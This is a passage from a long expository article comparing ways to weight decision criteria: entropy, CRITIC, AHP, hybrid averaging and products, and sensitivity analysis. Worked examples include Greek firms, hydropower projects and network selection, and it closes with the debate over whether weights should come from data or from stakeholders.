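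Under these methods, a criterion on which all the alternatives tie gets no weight. If one alternative then moves slightly ahead, min-max scaling stretches the difference to the full range from 0 to 1, and the weight jumps from zero to a substantial number. Dividing by the maximum avoids the jump because it keeps a small difference small. But the weights then depend on where the scale's zero is, so temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit would lead to different weights.

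### Zeros and near ties

In *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making*, Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) used simulated data on choosing a site for a water source. They found that too many zeros in a column distort the normalised scores and give a very large entropy weight to a criterion that hardly distinguishes the sites.

An invented fourth criterion for the Greek firms shows how this happens. Suppose seven of the firms have 20 licensed products and the eighth has 21. Min-max scaling turns this column into seven zeros and a one. The eighth firm then accounts for the whole column total, so the entropy is 0 and the criterion gets a weight of 0.724, more than profitability, market share and productivity combined.

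If seven firms have 21 products and one has 20, the column becomes seven ones and a zero. The shares are nearly equal, and the weight is only 0.144. The standard deviation gives the criterion a weight of 0.260 in both cases because the spread is the same.

The asymmetry also affects criteria where less is better. For these criteria, the analyst flips the column so that higher scores are better, which turns zeros into ones. The entropy weight therefore depends on whether the analyst flips the scores before calculating it. Mukhametzyanov recommends flipping first, but notes the counterargument that the information in a column should not depend on which end is desirable.

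Zhu and colleagues also object that entropy uses only the numerical distance between scores and ignores the classes they belong to. When a regulator sorts water into quality grades, for example, two sites with the same grade may be equally acceptable, but entropy weighting still counts the difference between them as large if their readings are far apart. It also counts the difference between two nearly identical readings as negligible, even if a grade limit falls between them.

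### Noise and double counting

A column of scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the decision. *COHERE* (2025), which uses several weighting methods to decide when a phone should switch between wireless networks, warns that entropy weighting may give too much weight to noisy or volatile measurements, especially when their range is uncertain or keeps changing. If a network's measured delay fluctuated, for example, delay would get more weight even though its measurements were less reliable.

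CRITIC can make this worse because noise is uncorrelated with the other indicators. Suppose five indicators have equal standard deviations. Four measure related things and have correlations of 0.8 with one another, and the fifth is pure noise. Each of the four related indicators has a conflict of 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6, and the noise has a conflict of 4. CRITIC gives the noise a weight of 0.385 and each of the others 0.154. Weighting by standard deviation alone would give all five a weight of 0.2.

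Suppose the analyst adds a fourth criterion for the Greek firms by tossing a coin for each one and entering 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If A, C, G and H get heads, the coin's correlations with the three real criteria are all between −0.06 and 0.05. The coin gets the largest CRITIC weight, 0.311, just ahead of market share with 0.307. Standard deviation and entropy weighting give it even more, 0.347 and 0.467, because a column of only zeros and ones has a very wide spread. The correlations reduce the coin's weight here because market share conflicts with the other criteria more than the coin does, but they increase it when the indicators mostly agree, as in the example with five.

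Data-driven weights also count wide spreads twice, because a criterion with a wide spread already has a strong influence on a weighted sum before anyone adjusts the weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine three uncorrelated variables, one with a variance of 7 and two with a variance of 1. With equal weights, the first variable accounts for 7/9, or 78 per cent, of the variance of the total. Weights proportional to the standard deviations would raise its share to 49/51, or 96 per cent.

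### Several formulas under one name

Some published versions of entropy weighting give weight to a criterion on which all the alternatives tie, though it should get none. *An expanded evaluation matrix for the entropy-weight TODIM method* (2025) uses entropy weights with TODIM, which ranks alternatives by how strongly each dominates the others. Its entropy formula divides each score by the column's maximum but does not turn the results into shares, and it omits the minus sign. If all the alternatives tie on a criterion, every normalised score is 1 and its logarithm is 0, but the criterion still gets a positive weight. Restoring the minus sign would give the tied criterion the largest weight.

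Dong and colleagues use another formula, which divides each value by the number of banks plus the sum of the squared values. This formula gives the ratio of loans to assets a weight of 0.181 and the ratio of branches to profit a weight of 0.095. Yet the banks' loan ratios lie between 0.44 and 0.64, while the branch ratio is 13 times as large at one bank as at another. The standard formula, applied to the raw ratios, would give the branch ratio about 50 times the weight of the loan ratio.

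They recommend entropy weighting because it produced the most stable rankings. They measure stability by dividing the best bank's total by the worst bank's, and they count a low value as stable. But a low value means the totals are close together, which if anything makes it easier for a small change to reorder the banks. Their recommendation is therefore weak evidence for entropy weighting in its usual form.

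### Repairs

Most of the proposed repairs change the normalisation, the measure of spread or the treatment of correlation. They are hard to compare because there is no standard of correctness for weights, as Mukhametzyanov admits about one of his own proposals. A repair can make the weights steadier or remove an anomaly, but nobody can check whether the new weights are more correct.

To move the scores away from zero, Mukhametzyanov suggests scaling every column to a fixed interval such as 0.2 to 0.7. This leaves the standard deviation weights and CRITIC weights unchanged. The firms' entropy weights change slightly, to 0.242, 0.301 and 0.458. For the invented criterion on which one firm has 21 products and seven have 20, the entropy weight falls from 0.724 to 0.427, which is still far too high for a difference of one product. The ends of the interval are also arbitrary, and he shows that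 moving them can change which criterion gets the most weight.

**Estimating probabilities from a distribution.** Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution, and Mukhametzyanov objects that an alternative's share of a column is not a probability. One method he proposes instead fits a normal distribution to each column, divides the range into equal intervals and calculates the probability that a score falls in each. Across his four sets of alternatives, this made the weights steadier for three of the five criteria. The method requires enough data to justify the normal distribution, and a test on only eight alternatives can detect only large departures from it. If the test rejects the normal distribution, he recommends asking an expert, so the analyst must again rely on judgment.

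**Using the gaps between scores.** His other version sorts the scores on each criterion and calculates entropy from the gaps between neighbours. Criteria where less is better need no flipping, and the normalisation no longer matters. In his results, the weights of four of the five criteria differ more between sets than those from ordinary entropy, although he writes that they differ less. The third criterion's weight, for example, ranges from 0.082 to 0.261. The version also gives zero weight to a criterion whose scores are evenly spaced, even though those scores separate every alternative from the next.

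**Adding correlation to entropy.** Multiplying 1 − *e*<sub>j</sub> by CRITIC's measure of conflict moves weight from criteria that overlap to those that do not. The result is still sensitive to zeros, as entropy weights are. For the firms, the weights are 0.195 for profitability, 0.392 for market share and 0.413 for productivity. The last two lie between the entropy and CRITIC weights, while profitability gets slightly less than under either method. Mukhametzyanov compared the combined weights with those of the two original methods and found no clear pattern.

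**Ignoring the sign of the correlation.** Mukhametzyanov also argues that CRITIC should use the absolute values of correlations, so that a negative correlation doesn't increase a criterion's weight. Two criteria with a correlation of −0.935 are almost as redundant as two with 0.935, since the score on one nearly determines the score on the other. With absolute values, the firms' weights become 0.386 for profitability, 0.363 for market share and 0.251 for productivity, which moves profitability from last to first.

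The argument for the original formula is that redundancy and conflict are different. Market share is the only one of the three criteria that favours firms like F and G, so an analyst who reduces its weight because productivity predicts it also weakens the opposing consideration. The right version depends on whether the correlation is supposed to detect repeated information or disagreement, and the analyst can't determine that from the data.

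**Using a different correlation.** The ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. Some researchers replace it with a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, or with a distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships. With rank correlations, the firms' CRITIC weights change little, to 0.215, 0.490 and 0.296. These versions still give noise a high conflict score, because noise has a low correlation of any kind.

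Žižović, Miljković and Marinković (2020), in *Objective Methods for Determining Criteria Weight Coefficients*, argue that min-max scaling exaggerates the standard deviations in CRITIC, because every column must contain a 0 and a 1. They divide by the maximum instead. Mukhametzyanov considers CRITIC correct only with min-max scaling, since otherwise the columns have different ranges and their standard deviations are not comparable. They disagree about whether a criterion's range, relative to its highest score, should affect its weight.

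Žižović and colleagues also multiply each criterion's result by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the average of the criterion's scores after each is divided by the highest. This gives more weight to criteria on which most alternatives score close to the best, and they acknowledge that it introduces some subjectivity. For the eight firms, the weights become 0.053 for profitability, 0.661 for market share and 0.286 for productivity.

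The new factor can defeat the purpose of the method by giving a large weight to a criterion on which the options barely differ. If seven firms have 21 licensed products and one has 20, the standard deviation is tiny, but the factor is about 167 because the average scaled value is so close to 1. In the simpler version of the formula, which leaves out the correlations, this criterion gets 74 per cent of the weight.

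**Enlarging the decision matrix.** The 2025 paper on TODIM proposes adding to the matrix of evaluations before calculating entropy weights, to make rank reversal less likely. In a larger matrix, each alternative should affect the weights less, as long as the additions stay the same when alternatives enter or leave. But someone has to decide what to add, and that choice also affects the weights.

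## Judged and data-driven weights on the same problem

The judge of the Greek firms put 0.637 of the weight on profitability. Entropy weighting puts 0.475 on productivity, and CRITIC puts 0.481 on market share. The table gives each firm's weighted sum of min-max scores under the three sets of weights.

| Firm | AHP total | Rank | Entropy total | Rank | CRITIC total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
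| A | 0.917 | 1 | 0.789 | 1 | 0.620 | 1 |
| B | 0.627 | 2 | 0.624 | 2 | 0.434 | 7 |
| C | 0.505 | 3 | 0.475 | 3 | 0.468 | 6 |
| D | 0.424 | 5 | 0.422 | 6 | 0.533 | 4 |
| E | 0.438 | 4 | 0.472 | 4 | 0.525 | 5 |
| F | 0.380 | 6 | 0.403 | 7 | 0.584 | 2 |
| G | 0.364 | 7 | 0.461 | 5 | 0.572 | 3 |
| H | 0.083 | 8 | 0.211 | 8 | 0.380 | 8 |

Firm A comes first and firm H last every time. Firm B is second under the AHP and entropy weights but seventh under CRITIC, while firm F climbs from sixth and seventh to second. (The 1995 paper that introduced CRITIC prints F and G in the wrong order, and B and C as well. The order above follows from its own scores and formula.)

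The eight firms form 28 pairs. AHP and entropy weights put 26 of them in the same order. Entropy and CRITIC agree on only 14, as do AHP and CRITIC. The two data-driven methods therefore differ from each other far more than entropy differs from AHP.

The reason is that market share conflicts with the other two criteria, which mostly agree with each other. The weight on market share therefore matters much more than how the rest is divided between profitability and productivity. AHP gives market share a weight of 0.10, entropy 0.27 and CRITIC 0.48.

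The agreement between AHP and entropy also depends on the judge. A judge with the opposite priorities, who gave market share 0.6 of the weight, would order 22 of the 28 pairs the same way as CRITIC but only 8 the same way as entropy.

### Published comparisons

*Analyzing the Impact of Subjective and Objective Approaches to Criteria Weighting* (2025) compares ways to reduce the environmental damage from the Maroon Dam in Iran. A panel of experts proposed the measures and the criteria. The effect on water quality had the largest weight under AHP (0.37), while operation and maintenance costs had the largest under entropy weighting (0.22). Both methods ranked the measures in the same order, with monitoring and controlling water quality first, although the paper concludes that the choice of weighting method affects the final ranking.

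Another comparison is less reassuring than it looks once the arithmetic is checked. In *A Comparative Study of AHP, ELECTRE III & ELECTRE IV*, Saracoglu (2015) scored seven small hydropower projects in Turkey on seven criteria. One expert compared the criteria in pairs and revised the answers until the seventh round, when the consistency ratio fell from 0.22 to just under 0.1. The table shows the resulting weights beside the entropy weights.

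| Criterion | AHP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm energy (output that is almost certain to be available) | 0.398 | 0.357 |
| Investment cost | 0.259 | 0.085 |
| Secondary energy (the rest of the output) | 0.216 | 0.102 |
| Net head (the effective drop of the water) | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| Discharge | 0.040 | 0.121 |
| Runoff | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Catchment area | 0.020 | 0.152 |

The two methods give firm energy nearly the same weight, but for different reasons. The expert thought it important, while entropy weighting is very sensitive to zeros, and four of the seven projects have no firm energy. The entropy weight for catchment area is almost eight times the expert's.

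Saracoglu reports that projects 3, 7 and 1 took the first three places and project 2 the last, whether the weights came from AHP, entropy or an equal split. But the published totals match the published scores only if a higher investment cost counts in a project's favour. If the scores use the reciprocals of the costs instead, so that cheaper projects score higher, project 3 still comes first under all three sets of weights. Project 5 comes second under AHP and entropy, and project 7 under equal weights. Project 2, which is cheap, comes fourth under AHP and last under entropy.

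Project 3 wins so easily because it has 69 per cent of the seven projects' combined firm energy. With the AHP weights, its firm energy alone gives it 0.27 points, more than any other project's total.

Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 19 banks. They combined five sets of weights with three ways of ranking, and the top four banks and the bottom two kept their places in all 15 combinations. The bank that always came first had the highest profit relative to its assets and the fewest branches relative to its profit. One bank in the middle of the table ranged from 5th to 16th.

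### When the two kinds of weight choose differently

The network study *COHERE* gives an example in which AHP and entropy weights lead to different choices. A phone can connect to a 5G station or to one of two WiFi access points, and the criteria are signal strength, the number of devices already connected, and delay. The study uses each set of weights in TOPSIS, a method that ranks the options with a score from 0 to 1, based on how close each is to the best value on every criterion and how far it is from the worst.

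| Alternative | Signal (dB) | Devices connected | Delay (seconds) | TOPSIS, AHP weights | TOPSIS, entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G station | −80 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| First WiFi point | −84 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Second WiFi point | −79 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

AHP selects the second WiFi point, which has the strongest signal and the shortest delay, because the judgments give signal a weight of 0.56. Entropy weighting gives a weight of 0.85 to the number of devices, the criterion with the most uneven scores, and selects the WiFi point that nobody is using.

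In a second example, the phone is close to the 5G station, which has 29 devices connected, compared with 3 and 1 for the WiFi points. Both methods rank the station first. The researchers wanted the phone to move to WiFi, so they changed one AHP judgment, making signal half as important as the number of devices instead of twice as important. The first WiFi point then ranked first and the station last.

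They left the other two judgments as they were, which raised the consistency ratio from about 0.02 to 0.09. That is within the usual limit of 0.1 but above the limit of 0.05 that Saaty later set for three items. The episode also shows how easily someone who already knows the desired answer can adjust judged weights to produce it. An analyst can't adjust entropy weights directly but can still change them by choosing a different scale.

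### What a comparison can show

There is no correct ranking of the firms, dams or banks, so none of these comparisons can show which set of weights is better. If two sets lead to the same ranking, the decision does not depend on the choice between them, but both could still be far from what the decision maker wants. Two sets can also easily agree when one alternative is strong on nearly every criterion, as the best bank was, or far ahead on the most important one, as project 3 was.

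Some comparisons judge one method by how far its weights are from the other's. Saracoglu, for example, describes the entropy and equal weights as poor predictions of the expert's weights. This assumes the expert is correct. An analyst who trusted the data more could equally call the expert's weights poor predictions of the entropy weights.

Unlike most studies, *COHERE* simulates what happens after the choice. Its virtual network had one 5G station, 14 WiFi points and up to 64 moving devices, and each version ran 15 times for an hour. With 64 devices, both sets of weights cut the load on the station by about a third compared with always choosing the strongest signal. The AHP weights gave 11 per cent more throughput (data transferred) than the signal rule, while the entropy weights gave about the same. The entropy weights did better on delay. With only 16 devices, the entropy weights gave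 10 per cent less throughput than the signal rule.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the weights, because the simulation also had another rule. If the station ranked first and the second-ranked alternative was a WiFi point with a strong enough signal, the phone went to the WiFi point. Even without this rule, the results would not show which weights were better. Someone would still have to decide how much extra delay is acceptable for more throughput, which is itself a judgment about weights.

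### Hybrid weights

Many analysts avoid choosing and combine the two sets. One way is a weighted average. If *u*<sub>j</sub> is the judged weight of criterion *j*, *v*<sub>j</sub> its data-driven weight and *a* the share given to the judge, then

*w*<sub>j</sub> = *a* × *u*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *v*<sub>j</sub>

The other common way is the normalised product, which multiplies the two weights of each criterion and rescales the results to sum to 1:

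*w*<sub>j</sub> = *u*<sub>j</sub> × *v*<sub>j</sub> / (sum of *u* × *v* over all criteria)

For the firms, an equal average of the AHP and CRITIC weights gives profitability a weight of (0.637 + 0.202) / 2 = 0.420. Multiplying the two weights for each criterion instead gives 0.129, 0.050 and 0.082, and dividing by their sum gives profitability a weight of 0.493. The last column of the table shows how many points of return on capital are worth one point of market share under each set of weights.

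| Weights | Profitability | Market share | Productivity | Points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | 0.637 | 0.105 | 0.258 | 4 |
| CRITIC | 0.202 | 0.481 | 0.317 | 59 |
| Even average | 0.420 | 0.293 | 0.288 | 17 |
| Normalised product | 0.493 | 0.193 | 0.314 | 10 |

These weights lead to the following totals.

| Firm | Even average | Rank | Normalised product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
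| A | 0.769 | 1 | 0.847 | 1 |
| B | 0.530 | 2 | 0.599 | 2 |
| C | 0.487 | 3 | 0.493 | 3 |
| D | 0.479 | 6 | 0.439 | 5 |
| E | 0.482 | 5 | 0.458 | 4 |
| F | 0.482 | 4 | 0.414 | 7 |
| G | 0.468 | 7 | 0.415 | 6 |
| H | 0.231 | 8 | 0.152 | 8 |

Under the even average, the scores of firms C to G are within 0.02 of one another, and F is ahead of E by 0.0004. AHP and CRITIC rank these firms in nearly opposite orders, so averaging cancels most of the differences and the resulting order carries almost no information. The ranking also depends on how the weights are combined, since F is fourth under the average and seventh under the product.

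Multiplying the two sets of weights and rescaling often gives a criterion a weight outside the range of the original two. Chen (2020) used this method in *A Novel Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Model for Building Material Supplier Selection* to choose among five suppliers in Taiwan. Product satisfaction had an entropy weight of 0.443 and an AHP weight of 0.392, but its combined weight was 0.504. The other two groups of criteria received less weight than under either method. When both methods favour the same criterion, multiplying exaggerates the preference. Combining the firms' AHP weights with themselves would raise profitability from 0.637 to 0.839 without adding any information. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling would prevent this.

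Al-Aomar uses the product only when the decision maker has partial preferences. He uses AHP alone when the decision maker can compare all the criteria, and entropy alone when they cannot compare any. His example is a machine shop that wants to improve or replace a milling machine. The manager considered the initial cost twice as important as maintenance or training, and the last two equally important. The entropy adjustment overrode these answers, making the initial cost weigh 2.5 times as much as maintenance and 3.4 times as much as training, but it changed no alternative's final total by more than about 0.001.

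### Who chooses the mixing share

The average needs a value for *a*, which neither the scores nor the pairwise comparisons supply. For the firms, A comes first and H last at every value. F comes second if the judge's share is below 0.38, and B does if it is above. At a share of one quarter, B is sixth. At three quarters, the order is the same as under AHP alone. An analyst who sets the share at 0.3 is therefore, in effect, choosing to rank F above B.

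Any rule for combining the two sets of weights, including an even split, involves a decision about how much to trust the judge, though a formula can hide it. One formula finds the weights with the smallest total squared distance from the two sets. It always gives the even average, because it counts a deviation from the judge's weights and a deviation from the data-driven weights as equally bad. Another formula picks the share for each set that spreads the firms' totals most widely. The variance of the totals is always largest at one end of the range, so this rule always discards one of the two sets, here CRITIC.

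Multiplying the two sets of weights still involves a choice about how much each set counts, even though the product has no mixing share. An analyst could raise either set to a power before multiplying, and a plain product sets both powers to 1.

### Whether the combination means anything

Averaging makes sense when several numbers estimate the same thing. If two people judge the distance from Philadelphia to Tokyo, their errors may partly cancel. Two judges with different priorities can also agree to meet halfway. A CRITIC weight measures how much the eight firms' scores vary and conflict, so it is neither a second estimate of the judge's priorities nor another person's view. Chen accepts that entropy weights also do not express importance "in the practical sense", but uses them to correct weights that are supposed to express it.

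The hybrid weights still set a rate of exchange between return and market share. Under the even average, one point of market share is worth 17 points of return, a rate nobody involved proposed.

Multiplying a judgment by a measurement does have a clear meaning when the judge gives the value of one point on each criterion and the data give the range of the scores. Under min-max scaling, each criterion's weight should be proportional to this product. If the judge says that a point of market share is worth 5 points of return, the products are 5 × 3.86 = 19.3 for market share and 1 × 95.6 = 95.6 for return. Entropy and CRITIC weights cannot replace the range in this calculation, because min-max scaling removes it before they are computed. The calculation also requires the judge to value single points, which judges are not usually asked to do in AHP.

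Advocates of hybrid weights argue that the data can offset a judge's bias or incomplete knowledge. Mixing in data-driven weights may help if they happen to pull against the bias, but the calculation doesn't show whether they do. For the firms, mixing in CRITIC moves the weights towards market share, and mixing in entropy moves them towards productivity, whatever errors the judge made.

Wolny (2025), in *Comparison of Key Weighting Methods in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, used the literature and his own judgment to rate eight weighting methods from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, such as ease of use, transparency and stability. His abstract lists two methods among the highest scorers: the hybrid of AHP and entropy, and the best-worst method, in which people compare every criterion only with the most and least important ones. But the ratings in his table add up to 30 for the best-worst method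 and 24 for the hybrid, which ties for last place with entropy, CRITIC and principal components. These totals give the seven criteria equal weight, and the ranking depends on that choice. If ease of use, data requirements and transparency did not count, the hybrid would tie for first.

### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of merging the two sets, an analyst can keep the judged weights, change them, and see when the ranking changes. For the firms, the most uncertain weight is that of market share, which AHP put at 0.105. Suppose the analyst raises it and lets profitability and productivity share the rest in the judge's proportions. The first changes among the leading places are these:

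| Weight of market share | Value of one point, in points of return | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 14 | F overtakes B for second place |
| 0.47 | 31 | F overtakes A for first place |

The judge would have to give market share more than four times its present weight before A lost first place, so A is the safe choice even if the decision maker doesn't accept an exact figure for that weight. If the shareholders want to invest in two firms, the analyst can ask whether a point of market share is worth more than about 14 points of return. This question is easier to answer than what the mixing share should be, and the answer settles the choice as long as the judge's view of profitability and productivity holds.

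A also ranks first with CRITIC weights, but the same test shows that it falls behind F if the weight of market share rises only slightly, from 0.481 to just over 0.50.

An analyst can also vary all the weights at once. If every possible set of positive weights for the three criteria counts equally, A comes first in about 73 per cent of them, F in 25 per cent and G in almost all the rest. Real judges do not choose weights at random, so these figures are not the probability that each firm is the best. They show that only someone who gives market share a great deal of weight would choose F.

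Chen raised and lowered the weight of each group of criteria by up to 50 per cent, and the ranking of the suppliers never changed. He took this as proof that the hybrid model is valid, but it shows only that the ranking is stable near those weights, which could still be wrong. His printed results for a 50 per cent increase are also identical to those for a 50 per cent decrease, which suggests a copying error.

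Varying a small weight by a percentage is a weak test of how much the ranking depends on it. Changing the weight on market share by up to 50 per cent either way keeps it between 0.05 and 0.16, and the order of all eight firms stays the same. That range excludes the 0.217 that the same judge might have given with swing weighting and the 0.481 from CRITIC. A better range would cover the weights that other elicitation methods and other stakeholders would give. The analyst can also test data-driven weights and report them separately, without deciding how much of CRITIC to mix into the judge's answers.

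## Whether weights should come from data or from stakeholders

For the Greek firms, AHP ranks firm B second, while CRITIC ranks firm F second. An investor with money for two firms has to choose one ranking and be able to defend it. Supporters of data-driven weights mostly argue that people are unreliable judges. Opponents answer that nobody can determine which criteria matter from a table of scores.

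### The case for data

People's weights depend on how an analyst asks for them. *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices* (Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which 20 experts weighted the eight indicators of the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries, once by dividing a budget of points and once with AHP. In most cases, their weights changed with the method. Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme consider the choice of weights generally arbitrary, especially when the weights come only from the opinions of researchers or survey respondents.

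A formula gives the same weights to anyone who applies it to the same table, so an analyst who wants a certain firm to win cannot adjust a judgment until it does. Wolny rates entropy, CRITIC and principal components 5 out of 5 for resistance to subjectivity, and AHP only 1. He also rates entropy above AHP for stability, which is hard to accept because the departure of firm H alone changed the entropy weights so much.

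Diakoulaki, Mavrotas and Papayannakis justified CRITIC by the information each criterion contributes. A criterion contributes little if it barely separates the firms or repeats another criterion. Their study also had no obvious decision maker to ask for weights, because it compared firms across an industry.

The same is true of most composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score for a country, a university or a region. Nobody has the authority to decide for the whole world how much income a year of schooling is worth. *2025 Southeast Asia Eleven Nations Influence Index Report* (Meng, 2025) therefore avoids expert scoring. It averages the entropy, CRITIC and principal component weights of indicators covering economic, military, diplomatic, and social and technological influence. The economy gets 35 to 40 per cent of the weight, and Indonesia, Singapore and Malaysia rank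 highest. Only five of the 55 pairs of countries are in a different order from the previous version of the index.

Meng still made many of the decisions himself. He chose the indicators, and he decided whether a high share of military spending in GDP raises or lowers a country's security influence, which a formula could not have determined. He counts it as lowering influence, although he also writes that limited defence spending holds Malaysia back.

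His index also shows that a formula makes a result reproducible only if the author used the published steps. Meng's first step replaces each value with the country's rank, so any indicator without ties becomes the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These indicators all have the same entropy, so they should get the same entropy weight. Yet Meng reports a much larger entropy weight for GDP because Indonesia's economy is so far ahead. Ranking removes the size of that lead, so the reported weights cannot come from the published steps.

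### From spread to importance

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, base their main objection to data-driven weights on David Hume's argument that statements about what is the case never imply what ought to be. A table of scores contains only facts, but an analyst who uses entropy weighting concludes from it that a point of market share should count as much as about 26 points of return on capital. That conclusion also requires the premise that a criterion matters more when the firms' scores on it are more uneven. This premise is a value judgment, and the scores provide no evidence for it. Mukhametzyanov, who works on data-driven methods himself, calls it a mistake to regard weighting as purely technical and therefore objective.

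Some researchers do state their premise. Meghnad Desai and Anup Shah weighted each item in a poverty index by the proportion of people who have it, because people feel a lack more keenly when most others do not share it. Joseph Deutsch and Jacques Silber give the example that more households own a refrigerator than a clothes dryer, so being without a refrigerator should count for more.

If 95 per cent of households own a refrigerator and 50 per cent own a dryer, Desai and Shah's rule gives the refrigerator a weight of 0.66 and the dryer 0.34. If an analyst codes ownership as 1 and non-ownership as 0, weighting by standard deviation gives the refrigerator 0.30, and entropy weighting gives it 0.07. All three rules use only the ownership figures, but Desai and Shah's has the advantage of resting on a testable claim about how people feel.

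A safety criterion is a harder test. In the following invented example, a hospital has to choose one of three techniques for hip replacement.

| Technique | Patients who survive (%) | Operations per week |
|---|---|---|
| P | 99.9 | 10 |
| Q | 99.5 | 12 |
| R | 99.0 | 16 |

If all three techniques had the same survival rate, data-driven methods would give survival no weight, which could not change the choice among them. But the survival rate could still be a reason to reject all three, which a ranking cannot show.

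The actual rates differ by less than one percentage point, but ten times as many patients die with R as with P. The next table shows the entropy weight of survival calculated in three ways, and the technique that ranks first when each weight is applied to min-max scores.

| Calculation | Weight of survival | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the raw survival rates | 0.0004 | R |
| Shares of the min-max scores | 0.45 | R |
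| Shares of the raw death rates | 0.93 | P |

Survival rates and death rates contain the same information, but patient safety gets either almost none of the weight or almost all of it, depending on which one the analyst enters. Preferring R to P means accepting nine more deaths per 1,000 patients in return for six more operations a week. The spread of values in each column is irrelevant to whether that is a good trade.

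A hospital using data-driven weights could exclude any technique below a minimum survival rate before calculating anything. That would prevent the worst result, but whoever sets the minimum is judging how much safety matters.

### What the data can settle

Stakeholders cannot set weights properly without data either, because they need to know the range of the scores.

Data can also reveal double counting, which happens when two indicators measure the same thing. Decancq and Lugo report correlations of about 0.8 between the dimensions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which are health, education and income. It is less clear whether this is double counting. Two thermometers in one room are highly correlated because they measure the same thing, but health and income are different things that are correlated because rich people and rich countries tend to be healthier.

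The overlap may even be what an analyst should care about. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, compares two societies of two people each. In one, the richer person has an income of €50,000 and a health score of 70, and the poorer has €40,000 and a score of 100. In the other, the health scores are swapped, so the poorer person is also less healthy. Both societies have the same average income and average health, and therefore the same score on an index calculated from those averages. But the second society is more unequal, and only the correlation between income and health shows it. Decancq and Lugo mention the philosopher Michael Walzer, who considers such correlations an essential feature of a society.

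Data-driven methods also differ in how they treat correlated indicators. CRITIC gives them less weight, while principal component analysis tends to give them more. Meng averages the two. A correlation suggests that two indicators may measure the same thing, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether they do.

### Whose priorities count

If people set the weights, someone has to decide which people. Individuals disagree about what makes a good life, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining their rankings into one for the whole society can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Some people's lives will therefore be assessed by values they do not share. Decancq and Lugo call this paternalism and consider it the basic problem with judged weights, just as they consider Hume's argument the basic problem with data-driven ones.

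Experts are usually the people asked to set weights. Massimiliano Mascherini and Bryony Hoskins, for example, asked 27 sociologists, political scientists, policymakers and education specialists to weight an index of active citizenship for the European Commission, and used the median answers. An expert panel may leave out some groups or be poorly informed, and even a well-chosen one may not think like the population.

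The Human Development Index, which weights its three dimensions equally, offers some evidence of such a gap. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire surveyed development researchers around the world and found average weights that did not differ significantly from equal ones. The Joint Research Centre reports that researchers usually found unequal weights when they inferred them from respondents' choices between alternatives. Both the questions and the people differed, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap.

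The make-up of a panel can decide a ranking, so whoever appoints the panel has more influence than anyone on it. Suppose ten people weight the criteria for the Greek firms, and each agrees either with the judge who put 0.637 on profitability or with the one who put 0.6 on market share. If the panel splits five to five and an analyst averages the weights, firm F comes second behind A. If someone who favours profitability replaces one person who favours market share, B comes second.

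Greco and colleagues think that, in theory, weights would ideally come from an open debate among experts, policymakers and citizens. They add that this works only when the index has a clear purpose and few indicators, and that it becomes harder across borders, because one country may put the economy first and another the environment.

Another response to paternalism is "benefit of the doubt" weighting, which gives each country or firm the weights that make it look best. In its simplest form, with weights that sum to 1, all the weight goes to a firm's best criterion. Firms A, B and F then tie for first place with a score of 1, and firm H comes fifth with 0.79 because of its market share, although F and G beat it on every criterion. Analysts usually set a minimum for each weight to prevent this. With a minimum of 0.2, H falls back to last place, so the analyst's choice of minimum determines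 how much one strong criterion can make up for weak ones. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) use this approach to make weights less subjective, but acknowledge that subjective decisions remain. Decancq and Lugo add that a country may do well on something because it is easy, not because its people value it.

### Collecting data about values

The choice between data and stakeholders is less stark when the data describe what people value. Björn Halleröd, for example, weighted each item in a deprivation index by the proportion of the population that considers it a necessity. Other researchers estimate from surveys how strongly health, income and employment are associated with life satisfaction, and use the estimates as weights. Decancq and Lugo call such methods hybrid. Unlike the hybrid weights that combine AHP with entropy or CRITIC, these weights come entirely from what people say about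 their own lives or priorities.

This only partly answers Hume's objection. A survey can show that 80 per cent of people consider heating a necessity, but an analyst who turns that finding into a weight still assumes that majority opinion should count. That assumption is easier to defend than the idea that unevenness makes a criterion important, because it gives the people the index describes a say in it.

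Stakeholders' answers may also be unreliable. The Joint Research Centre warns that people may not have settled preferences about unfamiliar choices and may form them during the survey, influenced by its wording. This is a reason to ask the questions in several ways and report the spread of the answers. It also leads some people to prefer formulas, but formulas that use only the data do not measure what people want.

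Decancq and Lugo also consider accepting a range of weights instead of a single set, and reporting only the comparisons that hold throughout it. Athanassoglou (2013) keeps a full ranking by treating every possible set of weights as a voter. With the first approach, the number of comparisons left depends on the data. Richard Becker and colleagues ranked 329 American metropolitan areas by quality of life in 1987, using criteria such as climate, health and security. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, and 59 could do either. If every set of weights is acceptable, such a ranking gives almost no information, so stakeholders still have to narrow the range.

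### Equal weights

A third position is to give every criterion the same weight, which is the most common scheme for composite indices, according to Greco and colleagues. Its users say that it is simple, or that they lack the theory, agreement or evidence to justify anything else. Susan Mayer and Christopher Jencks, who studied ten kinds of hardship, would have preferred to weight them by their importance to legislators and the public, but had no reliable basis for doing so.

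Equal weights have some practical advantages. Nobody can adjust them after seeing the results, and they stay the same from one edition of an index to the next. Data-driven weights change whenever the data do, so a country's score can rise because the weights changed.

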